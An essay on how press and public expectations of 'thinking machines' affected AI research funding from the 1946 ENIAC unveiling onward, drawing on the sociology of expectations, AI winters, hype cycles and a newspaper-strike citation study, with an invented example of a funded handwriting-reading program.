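# How press expectations about thinking machines shaped AI research and its funding

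## The press, the funders and the main periods of AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build systems with abilities people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. AI researchers have always depended on outside funding. Since February 1946, when the US Army presented ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to reporters, newspapers and magazines have told readers that machines will soon think, more insistently in some decades than in others. This coverage might bring money to research that would otherwise go unfunded, or end research that would otherwise continue. It might also make no difference, if funders take their advice from other sources.

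AI researchers have long disagreed about whether press expectations affect their funding. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel discussion on whether inflated expectations were about to ruin the field. Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, opened it by worrying that they might. His Yale colleague Roger Schank shared the worry but called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He thought the beliefs of big business mattered, rather than those of *Time* and *Newsweek* readers, because a disappointed company president could complain to someone near the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointment would reduce research funding. He considered four kinds of false expectation and concluded that the people who held them would simply end up better informed. He was too hopeful, as much of the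 money had gone by the end of the decade. But funding could also have fallen after a wave of publicity if Schank was right that the press was irrelevant. Most of the evidence on this subject has the same weakness.

The *thinking machine* is the popular image of the computer as an artificial mind rather than a calculating device. A *promissory narrative* is a public story that presents a research field as the route to a described future and so invites support for it. The sociology of expectations studies such stories to learn how statements about a technology's future influence money, effort and decisions in the present. *Hype* means expectations that run well ahead of the evidence available at the time, whether or not they later come true. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in a journal that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer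 did beat the champion in 1997 (Garvey 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*), but the prediction was still hype because it ran well ahead of the evidence available in 1958.

### Who gains and who loses by a bold claim

A researcher who makes a bold claim benefits early, while the harm comes later and affects everyone in the field. In *NLP Meets the World*, which advises language-technology researchers on talking to reporters, Wilson (2025) writes that a bubble brings publicity and abundant resources, that its collapse brings a sudden shortage, and that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. Any one researcher therefore gains little from restraint. The field's name helped researchers secure the early benefits. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* (2023), calls "artificial intelligence" a brand that researchers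 at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. Haigh argued in *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture of the same year, that under such a label even a small project with limited aims can count as a step toward the grand goal.

A claim that machines will soon think gives a journalist a story. Mitchell Waldrop, who wrote for the magazine *Science*, told the 1984 panel that reporters cover what interests their readers and themselves, which differs a good deal from what AI researchers regard as the real issues. He had just come from a seminar with a cross-section of the public. Most of them did not distinguish AI from computers in general, and their fears were as exaggerated as their hopes. A journalist can therefore present a claim about thinking machines as good news or bad. If the claim proves wrong, the reporter has lost little and can write about the failure.

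Funding officials also make promises, because they have to defend their budgets to superiors and legislators. In 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, called ARPA until the early 1970s) persuaded Congress to support a large new computing program by promising direct military applications, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Officials who make such promises share the researchers' embarrassment when the deadline passes and the promises are unmet.

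Exaggerated claims give critics a target, but critics can overclaim too. In 1969 J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories published a letter against the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who believed that a computer could recognize continuous speech. In 1971 ARPA funded speech recognition research at $3 million a year for five years, against the advice of a committee that Pierce chaired. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling a program that took dictation at a natural pace. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, reports both the letter and the product.

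### Three techniques

In symbolic AI, a computer follows explicit rules to manipulate symbols that stand for facts and objects. For example, Simon and Newell's 1956 program Logic Theorist proved theorems by searching through possible reasoning steps and using rules of thumb to discard unpromising ones. This approach dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s.

A neural network is a system of simple connected units that loosely imitate nerve cells. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, without anyone writing rules for it. A network trained on many handwritten digits can then classify a new one. Today's chatbots are far larger neural networks.

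An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow task. Mycin, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used such rules to diagnose blood infections. Expert systems are a form of symbolic AI limited to one task, which made them products companies could buy.

The goals of AI research are easy to explain in a newspaper, even though the research itself is not. The National Research Council remarks that the aims of AI can be stated in ordinary language, as a machine that thinks or learns, far more than those of most computer science, and that this makes performance hard to measure. The same words suit both headlines and grant proposals, but they don't specify when the work would be done.

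### Who paid

Private money came first. The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field under its new name, and IBM and Bell Laboratories paid for their own researchers to attend. By then the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research were supporting Simon and Newell, partly through the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the Air Force had set up. These sums were small compared with those that followed in 1962, when ARPA opened an office for information processing and began funding MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. One MIT project on shared computing spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first director, supported AI for military reasons, as he considered it a key to advanced command-and-control systems.

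The field depended on a few sponsors because, as Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, needed large and expensive computers, and for decades produced little with clear commercial potential. Researchers therefore had to persuade rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close. But they were persuading people they knew. ARPA backed its chosen groups without formal competition, and Licklider had taught at MIT before he funded it and went back there afterwards, so he had better sources on its research than newspapers.

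Civilian research councils played a smaller part at first. The US National Science Foundation made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s, and took on more of the basic research once Congress began to push the military out of it. In Britain, the money at stake in the early 1970s came from the Science Research Council. By 1988 civilian agencies supplied 41 percent of US federal spending on basic AI research, up from 27 percent in 1984. The military supplied more than 90 percent of federal spending on applied AI research throughout that period. Applied research accounted for most of the growth in total federal AI spending, which rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The National Research Council, which reported these figures, warns that the budget categories behind them are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

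Companies and venture capitalists invested heavily in AI in the 1980s, withdrew at the end of the decade and returned in the 2010s, when Google, Facebook and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on neural networks. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) describes this as a change from a government-funded and mostly academic field to an investor-funded and mostly commercial one. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million.

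Press stories probably carry more weight with thousands of investors who have never visited a laboratory than with a few officials who know the laboratories well, because the investors have much less to go on apart from what the companies tell them. The effect extends beyond share prices. Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial potential drives the booms, and that the busts that follow hurt research funding as well as investment.

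### Chronology, 1946 to 2026

The US Army unveiled the ENIAC computer in 1946. The same year saw the first of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains* in 1949, and Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which met the next year. The US government founded ARPA in 1958, and ARPA opened its computing office in 1962. The ALPAC committee reported on machine translation in 1966. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple neural networks, in 1969. That year Congress also restricted the basic research that the military could support. James Lighthill's report on AI appeared in Britain in 1973. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computer project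 in 1981, and DARPA announced its Strategic Computing program in 1983. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for training many-layered neural networks in 1986, shortly before the market for expert systems collapsed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Hinton's group in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network in 2012. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the investor-funded boom that followed was still running in December 2026.

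### AI winters

An *AI winter* is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. The phrase was in use by 1984, when Drew McDermott told the panel that some people took it to mean that every startup fails, the large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will pay for anything connected with AI. The conventional history has two winters, one in the mid-1970s and one from the late 1980s into the early 1990s. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives this count, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the first to a sense that the research was not living up to its own hype. Among historians, Garvey accepts both winters, but Haigh holds that the first never happened.

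The definition is open to dispute because it combines funding with interest, and the two need not fall together or everywhere. Even the winter of the late 1980s, which hardly anyone disputes, was uneven. Investors stopped backing startups, and grants became harder to get. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). But Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses, and in South Korea funding for AI rose during the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) puts sixteen published drawings of AI's ups and downs on a single scale, from +10 for summer to −10 for winter. The years of the Semantic Web, an effort to make web pages readable by machines, generally rate as winter, even though research on it was active.

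Causes are also hard to date. The computer scientist James Hendler, whose account Wilson summarizes, traced the AI winter of the 1980s partly to US government cuts in the 1970s. He thought the cuts took five to ten years to have an effect because projects already approved continued to completion. The federal figures fit this account poorly, since they rise steeply from 1984 to 1988. Still, a lag of about that length would undermine any attempt to match headlines to budgets year by year.

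### Press claims, private claims and recorded reasons

Arguments about publicity and funding often confuse what newspapers printed, what researchers told funders privately, and the reasons funders recorded for their decisions. In the case of the Dartmouth workshop, the last two differed widely. McCarthy and his three co-applicants told the Rockefeller Foundation that they would start from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They asked for $13,500. Robert Morison, the foundation's director for biological and medical research, offered $7,500 in a November 1955 reply quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center. He explained that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and called the grant a "modest gamble". His reason had more to do with the field's obscurity than with its promise. The National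 Research Council gives a rival explanation for why the foundation listened at all, which is that one of the applicants was Claude Shannon, the celebrated founder of information theory.

According to the National Research Council, the founders' bold visions "became magnified into excessive claims" on their way to the public. This account puts some of the blame on the people who reported them. But the Council's own notes list bold predictions that Simon, Newell and Minsky published under their own names. Reporters added some of the exaggeration in the newspapers and accurately quoted some of it from researchers, and one has to check each article to tell which.

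The recorded reason for a funding decision may not be the real one. When DARPA ended its speech program after five years, some of its managers believed that the researchers had missed their targets. Licklider thought that they had met the main ones but lost the money because they had no "conspicuously good demonstrable device". If he was right, the program ended because of poor showmanship rather than a technical result, but this happened inside the agency, with no reporter present. The National Research Council concedes that its chapter on AI takes little from the funding agencies' files and rests mainly on published accounts and interviews. Much of what it reports about funders' motives therefore comes from people recalling events years later, many of whom had received the money. A document from the time in which an official cites a public story as a reason for granting or refusing money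 would be much stronger evidence of the press's influence than a headline followed by a grant.

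## How expectations can change what gets researched

A newspaper story can alter research only if someone acts on it, such as an official who adds a line to a budget or a company that opens a department. The sociology of expectations studies such actions, mostly in fields other than AI. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente laid much of its groundwork in his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), which argued that statements about a technology's future protect some research activities and even require them. He studied this at three scales. Expectations set the agenda of a single research project at the chemical company AKZO and protected it. A whole community formed around membrane technology because of what the technology might become. The worldwide race for high-definition television drew on a general belief in Western culture that technology promises progress.

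The AKZO case shows that promises can steer research inside a company, so evidence that promises influence research does not by itself show that press coverage does.

Sociologists call a statement *performative* when it helps to bring about or change what it describes. In Robert Merton's standard example, a prediction that a bank will collapse leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses. Pierre-Benoît Joly applies the idea to technology in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*. A technology that people expect to succeed attracts money and users, and improves as people use it. Alternatives without early support may never recover. In agricultural research, for example, Joly thinks investment in genetically modified crops has shut out ecological farming methods that might have been just as valuable.

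A prediction can be performative, meaning that it influences what people do, even if it never comes true. A laboratory can spend ten years on research prompted by a wrong prediction. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, warn against confusing what a prediction describes with the effects it has, since many eagerly predicted technologies never arrived.

By the early 2000s this work had become a small field. Its scholars set up the Expectations Network in 2002, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial, introduced the subject. The network describes expectations as "fundamentally decisive" for the fortunes of technologies. Researchers who start from this strong assumption will easily find promises that came before funding, and have less reason to look for promises that nobody funded.

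### The promise–requirement cycle

Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. In this *promise–requirement cycle*, a promise, once accepted, wins resources and becomes an obligation against which people judge the work. Van Lente and Arie Rip developed the idea further in 1998. The example below is invented, including all its figures.

The cycle begins with a claim. A university laboratory shows reporters a program that reads doctors' handwritten prescriptions. It correctly reads 90 out of 100 prescriptions from a single clinic. The laboratory's director says that such programs could end prescription errors within five years, and several newspapers print the claim. According to Joly, a promise must address a problem that people recognize and come from someone they find credible, and that credibility depends on past work and connections. The director's promise meets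 both conditions, because people already know that misread prescriptions harm patients and the laboratory has a good reputation.

The next stage is uptake, when other people use the claim for their own purposes. A health official repeats it in a speech, a computer company puts it in a brochure, and two more universities start handwriting projects to avoid falling behind. None of them has to be sure that the director is right. The sociologist Kornelia Konrad argues that widely shared expectations motivate and guide the people involved in an innovation, which helps explain why so many groups accept rising expectations and add to them.

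The health agency then announces a program to end prescription errors and awards the laboratory $10 million over five years. It turns down a $1 million proposal for a printed form with boxes for doctors to tick. The director's opinion is now an official commitment, and the person who signed the award will have to defend it.

The award creates a *protected space*, meaning funding and freedom from ordinary tests of usefulness, based on a promise. For the first two years, no pharmacy has to use the program, and nobody compares its cost with a pharmacist's wages. Such protection can be sensible, since a new technology rarely beats an established one at the start. It also lets the promise change what gets researched most directly, because the laboratory hires twenty people to work on handwriting who would otherwise be doing something else.

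The agency has to show that it is spending the money well, so it sets milestones. The program must read 95 percent of prescriptions from ten clinics by the end of the second year and 99 percent by the end of the fifth. The laboratory agrees because it can hardly refuse after telling reporters that errors would end.

The agency judges the results at the end of the fifth year. The program's error rate on prescriptions from the ten clinics has fallen from 10 percent to 4 percent, on much more varied handwriting than in the original demonstration. But the milestone allowed 1 percent. A pharmacy that fills 1,000 prescriptions a day would face about 40 misreadings instead of the permitted 10. The agency could reasonably call this a failure, even if a computer scientist could reasonably call it good progress. If the laboratory now offers to read typed forms instead, a new cycle may begin with a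 smaller promise.

American research on machine translation went through nearly the full cycle between 1954 and 1966. Many other promises are never taken up. Others lead to a mandate with too little funding, or to work that loses its protection before it has had time to succeed. Funders may also quietly relax the milestones.

The press can most clearly influence research when a laboratory makes a claim and when an agency takes it up. It can do so again when the results are judged, because a public failure is harder to excuse than a private one. In between, the laboratory and the agency deal with each other directly. Press coverage may also play no part in the agency's initial interest if the official heard about the program from the director.

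### Who believes a promise most firmly

People who take up a promise about a technology are often surer of it than those who work on the technology. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this pattern the *certainty trough* because, on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the line is high at both ends and dips in the middle. As Brown and Michael explain, researchers at the laboratory bench are uncertain because they know how much can go wrong with an experiment. Outsiders and competitors may have doubts for moral, economic or political reasons. People in between, who use the results without having seen how they were produced, are the most certain.

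Investors and corporate buyers of AI would usually belong in the middle, as would an official who reads summaries of research but does not visit laboratories. Newspapers give these people the result without most of the researchers' doubts.

Simon and Newell do not fit the certainty trough easily, since they were as close to the research as anyone and still made the failed chess prediction. Brown and Michael suggest that a scientist can play two roles, as a cautious researcher in the laboratory and as an entrepreneur when seeking investment. Many of the AI specialists interviewed for Galanos's *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) admitted to something similar. But this explanation makes the trough hard to refute, since one can always say that a confident scientist was acting as an entrepreneur. It is safer to treat the trough as a tendency and to find out what each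 funder knew.

### How far disappointment spreads

When the hypothetical handwriting program misses its target, the agency can draw several conclusions that all fit the test result. It might blame the laboratory and fund another one. It might blame the method, perhaps hand-coded rules about the shapes of letters, and pay for a neural network instead. Or it might decide that machines cannot read handwriting and leave the field.

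Konrad found that people interpret a project's results in light of the same expectations the project was supposed to test. While enthusiasm is high, people take a result of 96 percent as a sign that the system is nearly ready, but once enthusiasm has gone, they take the same result as proof that the critics were right. She attributes sudden reversals in a technology's reputation to this interaction between shared expectations and the results of particular projects.

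Expectations about a single project tend to change quickly, while expectations about a whole field last longer, and beliefs about a technology's place in society usually last longest. Joly notes that nobody normally tests the broadest promises, such as the claim that biotechnology will transform medicine. But the failure of a narrower promise can still lead people to reassess them, as critics and the US Food and Drug Administration did with biotechnology as a whole when gene therapy disappointed people.

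Stable institutions can limit the damage when high expectations are disappointed. Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, studied the enthusiasm for hydrogen and fuel cells. They found that the later disappointment did harm mostly where people had not turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. A laboratory that depends on annual grants may be less able to survive a year of bad press than one with permanent posts.

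Brown and Michael show how memories of an earlier failure affect the next promise. They interviewed people involved with xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into humans. In the early 1990s, one of the main British companies in the field expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. The interviewees thought such hopes had been naive, but the hopes had still affected regulation. An official recalled that the regulatory body included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone had expected whole organs rather than treatments that used animal cells.

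The interviewees agreed about the past but drew different lessons from it. A kidney surgeon expected research on human stem cells to move quickly, arguing that it did not go against basic biology as putting a pig's kidney into a person did. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to run into the same problems, arguing that scientists in any new field that needs investors are under pressure to exaggerate. Brown and Michael regard both views as performative, because the surgeon's helps stem cell research win support and the researcher's makes support harder to get. AI researchers also affect support for their field when they invoke past AI winters, whether to warn colleagues or to explain why this time is different.

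In March 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a genetically edited pig kidney into a living patient. The promises made about xenotransplantation in the early 1990s were hype, but anyone who concluded from their failure that the technology would never work was also wrong.

### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of promise and disappointment is the *hype cycle*, a curve of expectations over time that the technology consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Interest starts with a "technology trigger", such as a striking demonstration, and climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations". It then drops into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects fail. More companies later pay for trials and learn what the technology is good for (the "slope of enlightenment"), and the technology enters ordinary use (the "plateau of productivity"). Gartner advises more than 10,000 companies, many of which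 use the curve to decide when to invest.

The curve describes a shape without explaining who owes what to whom, whereas the promise–requirement cycle describes how an obligation forms. The cycle also doesn't predict that the technology will recover after a failure.

There are good reasons not to treat the hype cycle as a law. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert (2016), in *The Hype Cycle Model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, which have fared very differently. Internet telephony became an ordinary way to make a call. Gene therapy took until the late 2010s to produce more than a handful of approved treatments. High-temperature superconductors caused great excitement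 in the late 1980s and are still used mainly in specialized equipment. An investor in 1990 could not have used the hype cycle to decide which technology to buy or how long to wait, even though one can draw a curve with a peak and a trough through each of these histories.

Some technologies also spread without much hype. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of factory automation. Programmable logic controllers, which switch machinery on and off in sequence, arguably changed factories more but attracted far less attention.

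Brown and Michael also note that people often reason in a circle. They infer that a technology is young because expectations are high, then explain the high expectations by saying that the technology is young. An analyst who uses expectations to place a technology on the curve can't then use the curve to explain those expectations. Drawings of AI's summers and winters have the same problem, because they may show the artist's impression of enthusiasm instead of a count of grants or researchers.

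The hype cycle may also be performative, meaning that it seems accurate partly because many people believe it and act on it. If enough companies believe that a technology is entering the trough and postpone their purchases, they will deepen the trough.

### AI as a promising technology

In *Artificial intelligence: a "promising technology"*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) applies the theory to AI. He says the usual account is that exaggerated expectations led to disappointments, while faster computers, better methods and more data kept the field moving. He accepts that technical progress is central but doubts that it can explain why interest kept returning. He hypothesizes that new promises drove each stage of AI's development. A promise has to be general enough to interest many people, but close enough to current research that they don't dismiss it as a fantasy. He tests this on Germany since the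 1970s, using policy papers, websites, specialist publications and 19 interviews with AI experts in business and universities.

German AI began as a small scientific specialty that established computer scientists resisted. At a meeting in Bonn in February 1975, its supporters set out a program for the field that promised mainly scientific advances, and research policymakers took an increasing interest. A commercial promise followed in 1980, when the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told the German Informatics Society's annual conference that AI programs built on expert knowledge had enormous economic potential, in uses from medical diagnosis to mineral exploration. Japan's Fifth Generation project soon gave German policymakers another reason to invest. Companies joined in, and universities and new institutes expanded their research.

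By the end of the decade, expert systems had clearly fallen far short of what companies expected. Businesses cut their AI research sharply and gave less money to the new institutes. Officials, who had wanted commercial success from the start, also became more skeptical. But the institutes largely survived. Jörg Siekmann, a leading German researcher, wrote in 1994 that the boom had left a research structure without equal in Europe. Hirsch-Kreinsen calls the following years a consolidation rather than simply a crisis, with more modest promises and research on a wider range of methods, including neural networks. Much larger promises followed in the 2010s, based on advances in neural networks and tied to a national plan to computerize industry.

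This history fits the promise–requirement cycle well, especially in the 1980s, when a commercial promise brought in money and then became the standard that German AI failed to meet. It also agrees with Bakker and Budde's finding about hydrogen, because the parts of German AI that had become institutions outlasted the companies' enthusiasm.

His account is weaker as evidence about causes. Promises appear at every stage, including the quiet ones, so they alone can't explain why some stages boomed. The boom of the 2010s also followed a real technical advance, and his account gives no way to separate the advance's effect from that of the promises. Newspapers have only a small part in the early stages. People made their promises at scientific conferences and in position papers, and the officials who responded could learn of the promises there.

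### An experiment caused by a newspaper strike

The effect of press coverage is hard to study because journalists choose what to cover. When scientists pay more attention to research that has been in the newspapers, the coverage may be the cause, or reporters may have picked the best research. In 1991 the sociologist David Phillips and colleagues separated these explanations in *Importance of the Lay Press in the Transmission of Medical Knowledge to the Scientific Community*.

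Phillips and colleagues compared *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *New York Times* had covered with similar articles that it had not. The covered articles received 72.8 percent more scientific citations in the first year after publication, and they remained ahead in each of the ten years studied.

The higher citation counts of medical articles covered by the *Times* could mean that its reporters had good judgment. But for about three months in 1978, a strike kept the newspaper from being distributed. Its journalists still chose medical articles to cover for an "edition of record", but the public and scientists could not read the coverage. If the journalists had merely been picking articles that scientists would have cited anyway, those articles should still have been cited more. Instead, the articles covered during the strike received no more citations than the ones the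 *Times* passed over.

This is unusually good evidence that a newspaper can influence scientists, who have better sources than the general public and might be expected to ignore the press. The strike part of the study is small, though, because a weekly journal publishes only about a dozen issues in three months. With so few articles, chance could hide a moderate difference.

The study did not examine funding. Citing an article takes almost no effort, while a grant commits an agency to years of spending and usually involves reviewers, a budget and rival applicants. A scientist may cite an article just because a newspaper brought it to mind, but an official who learns of a project in the same way still has many chances to decide against it. The articles had also already passed review at a respected journal, unlike many announcements of thinking machines. Finally, Phillips and colleagues measured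 attention to individual papers, whereas the claim about AI concerns how a field fared over decades.

### Four tests for a claim about press influence

No strike stopped newspaper coverage just before a major decision about AI funding, so a historian who claims that press coverage affected funding has to rely on other evidence. The historian can use four questions to assess that evidence.

One requirement is that the story came before the decision, and before the private commitment that often precedes it. If the health agency in the invented example had settled its budget in March and the newspapers reported the demonstration in April, the reports could not have caused the award, even if the agency officially announced it in May. The gap can also be too long. If a cut comes eight years after a wave of publicity, a new government, a war or a failed project could have caused it instead.

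The person who made the decision must also have had access to the story, directly or through someone else. A press cutting in an agency's files would show this, as would a legislator quoting a headline at a hearing. A newspaper's circulation is much weaker evidence. The story must also have added something to what that person already knew. Cases involving ARPA's early computing officials would often fail this part of the test, because those officials had personal ties to the laboratories.

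A funder's recorded reason for a decision is good evidence of what influenced it, particularly in a document from the time, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's letter about the Dartmouth workshop. But officials also choose reasons that their superiors will accept. An official who has already decided to end a program may add a hostile article to the file because it supports that decision. A private note written before the decision is therefore better evidence than a public justification issued afterwards.

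The hardest evidence to find is a comparison case, either similar research that had less publicity or similar publicity in a place where funders behaved differently. Hirsch-Kreinsen reports that the fierce criticism of AI in the United States and Britain hardly affected German research in the 1970s. Anyone who blames that criticism for cuts elsewhere has to explain why it did so little harm in Germany. The field may have been too new there for researchers to have broken any promises, or German funders may have wanted different things. Comparisons within one agency avoid some of these difficulties. If an agency's spending on a much-publicized AI project and on unpublicized computing research both rose by half in the same year, a larger budget would explain the AI project's increase better than press coverage would.

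## How the computer came to be described as a thinking machine, 1946–1975

On February 14, 1946, reporters gathered at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Engineering to see ENIAC, a computer the US Army had kept secret during the war. It weighed 30 tons, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes and had cost about $500,000. The Army had wanted it to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners where a shell will land, but the engineers finished it three months after Japan surrendered. Its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

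Arthur Burks, a mathematician on the team, gave the demonstration. He told the reporters that he was about to add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. ENIAC finished in one second, before they had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would need 30 seconds to reach its target. The Army's human calculators needed three days for the same calculation. Burks's account appears in *ENIAC* (1995), a study of the publicity by the computer scientist Dianne Martin. Martin puts the event on a Saturday and the stories in the Sunday papers, but February 14, 1946 was a Thursday, and many of the headlines she lists are dated February 15.

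The demonstration made ENIAC look more independent than it was. Six women had worked out how to configure and wire it for each problem, but nobody told the reporters about their work. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* argues that the engineers were presenting ENIAC as an autonomous, intelligent machine, which suited a military that wanted to show its technical strength as the Cold War began. Hiding the programmers was misleading, but it is harder to show that anyone wanted reporters to think ENIAC was intelligent. The War Department cautioned that ENIAC did not replace original, creative human thinking, and the *New York Journal-American* printed the warning under a headline that called ENIAC an "Army 'Robot Brain'".

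### What the headlines said

Martin used *content analysis*, the systematic coding of texts to find recurring themes and terms. She collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and coded only their headlines, looking for nouns that named ENIAC, adjectives that described it and verbs that attributed actions to it. The recurring nouns were "brain", "robot", "human", "calculator" and "computer". The headlines also presented ENIAC as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. According to the *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin*, the "30-Ton Electronic Brain" thought faster than Einstein.

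Martin does not report how many headlines fell into each category. Of the 26 that she reproduces from February 15, the first day of coverage, ten contain the word "brain". One of these, the *Baltimore Sun*'s "Mechanical Mathematician 'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man", plays on an ordinary expression for someone's invention. In their headlines, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Daily Globe* wrote only of a computer or calculator.

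Martin's clippings came from the records of a lawsuit between the computer makers Sperry Rand and Honeywell, which included personal papers of John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors. She assumes the clippings are representative, but such a collection may overrepresent the most striking or flattering stories, and it's hard to tell what it leaves out.

Coding only headlines is a larger problem when studying what readers learned. In 1946 Time magazine called ENIAC the latest and greatest "mechanical brain", then explained that it did nothing mysterious, since people can break the hardest mathematical problem down into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Martin replies that casual readers see only the headlines. His reply is reasonable for the general public, but an official deciding whether to buy a computer would probably have read past them.

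### Did the publicity help to pay for EDVAC?

Martin argues that the organizers had a financial reason for staging a dramatic event. Vannevar Bush at MIT, Howard Aiken at Harvard and George Stibitz at Bell Laboratories had thought ENIAC a foolish project that would waste government money better spent on proven kinds of calculator. In her view, the press conference was meant to answer these critics and win public support for spending more on the Moore School's next computer, EDVAC. If so, the organizers were using the coverage of ENIAC as a promissory narrative to get funding for EDVAC.

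Her explanation is plausible, but she cites no letter, memo or budget request in which anyone gives this reason. The timing also fits poorly, because the Army was already paying for EDVAC's design, and the mathematician John von Neumann had circulated his draft report on it, written under an Army contract, in June 1945. Publicity could still have made it easier to keep the funding. But the chief of Army Ordnance and the head of its research branch both posed for the official photograph at the unveiling, so they did not need newspapers to learn what ENIAC could do.

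Martin also suggests that public excitement helped computers spread. In the decade after the announcement, the number of electronic computers grew from two to more than 200, in 15 countries. The historian William Aspray attributes this growth to scientific and commercial factors. Martin adds public enthusiasm, but she does not identify a buyer it influenced.

### Scientists who objected and scientists who joined in

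The British mathematician and physicist Douglas Hartree had tested ENIAC and described it soberly in *Nature* in October 1946. On November 1, *The Times* of London published an article headed "An Electronic Brain". Hartree complained about the headline in a letter to the editor, which the newspaper printed a week later under a heading that called the term misleading.

His protest changed little. On November 6 a press release for the British government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research announced that the National Physical Laboratory had designed "a New Automatic Brain", so in this case the word "brain" came from the government rather than from reporters. American newspapers then reported that a British robot would out-think the American one.

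ENIAC's inventors were more careful. Mauchly told the *Baltimore Sun* that the machine would free scientists from long calculations but would not replace original thought. When a high school student asked him about algebra, he replied in writing that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, so someone had to work out the steps first. Alan Turing, who designed the new British computer, also rejected the idea that it could completely replace the human brain, but he did not rule out that machines might one day think. Four years later he proposed his imitation game as a way to judge whether a machine could think.

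Other specialists welcomed the comparison with the brain. Edmund Berkeley, who had worked with computers in the insurance business and helped found the Association for Computing Machinery, published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* in 1949. The book explained the new computers to general readers and argued that a machine that calculates, draws conclusions and makes choices does think. In 1953, an early issue of the trade magazine *Computers and People* carried "Brains: Electronic and Otherwise" by A. S. Householder of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The title shows that specialists used the word "brain" among themselves, though not whether Householder accepted the comparison.

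Companies and film studios spread the image further. IBM put a large calculator called the SSEC on public display, and *The New Yorker* ran a cover story about it. According to Gil Press's *Creating the Public Image of Computers* (2013), the SSEC was also the model for EMERAC, the "Electronic Brain" in the 1957 film *Desk Set*.

### What the public believed

In 1963 Robert Lee surveyed Americans' attitudes to computers, publishing the results in 1970. He found two outlooks, which Morrison summarizes in *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) as seeing computers as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines". The second outlook included the beliefs that computers can think as a human being thinks and that there is no limit to what they can do, along with the feeling that "electronic brain machines" are rather strange and frightening.

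Martin observes that newspapers had been printing these images for nearly twenty years, and she concludes that the press shaped public attitudes. The match is weak evidence for that conclusion, because there was no survey from before 1946 to compare with Lee's, and people could have found the same image in films, books and scientists' own articles. The questionnaire also used the phrase "electronic brain machines", so agreement doesn't show that people would have chosen those words themselves. Martin reports that a significant number agreed with the statements but gives no percentages. According to a history of computer marketing by the Computer History Museum, most people in the 1950s saw the computer as a calculator, but the history cites no survey.

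Lee's results also make it harder to connect the image of the thinking machine with funding, because a taxpayer or company director who sees computers as useful tools has a good reason to pay for them without believing that they think. Later surveys still found some awe, according to Martin, but the Australians in Morrison's survey were more concerned about lost jobs, dehumanization and control.

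### Two magazines that scientists wrote for

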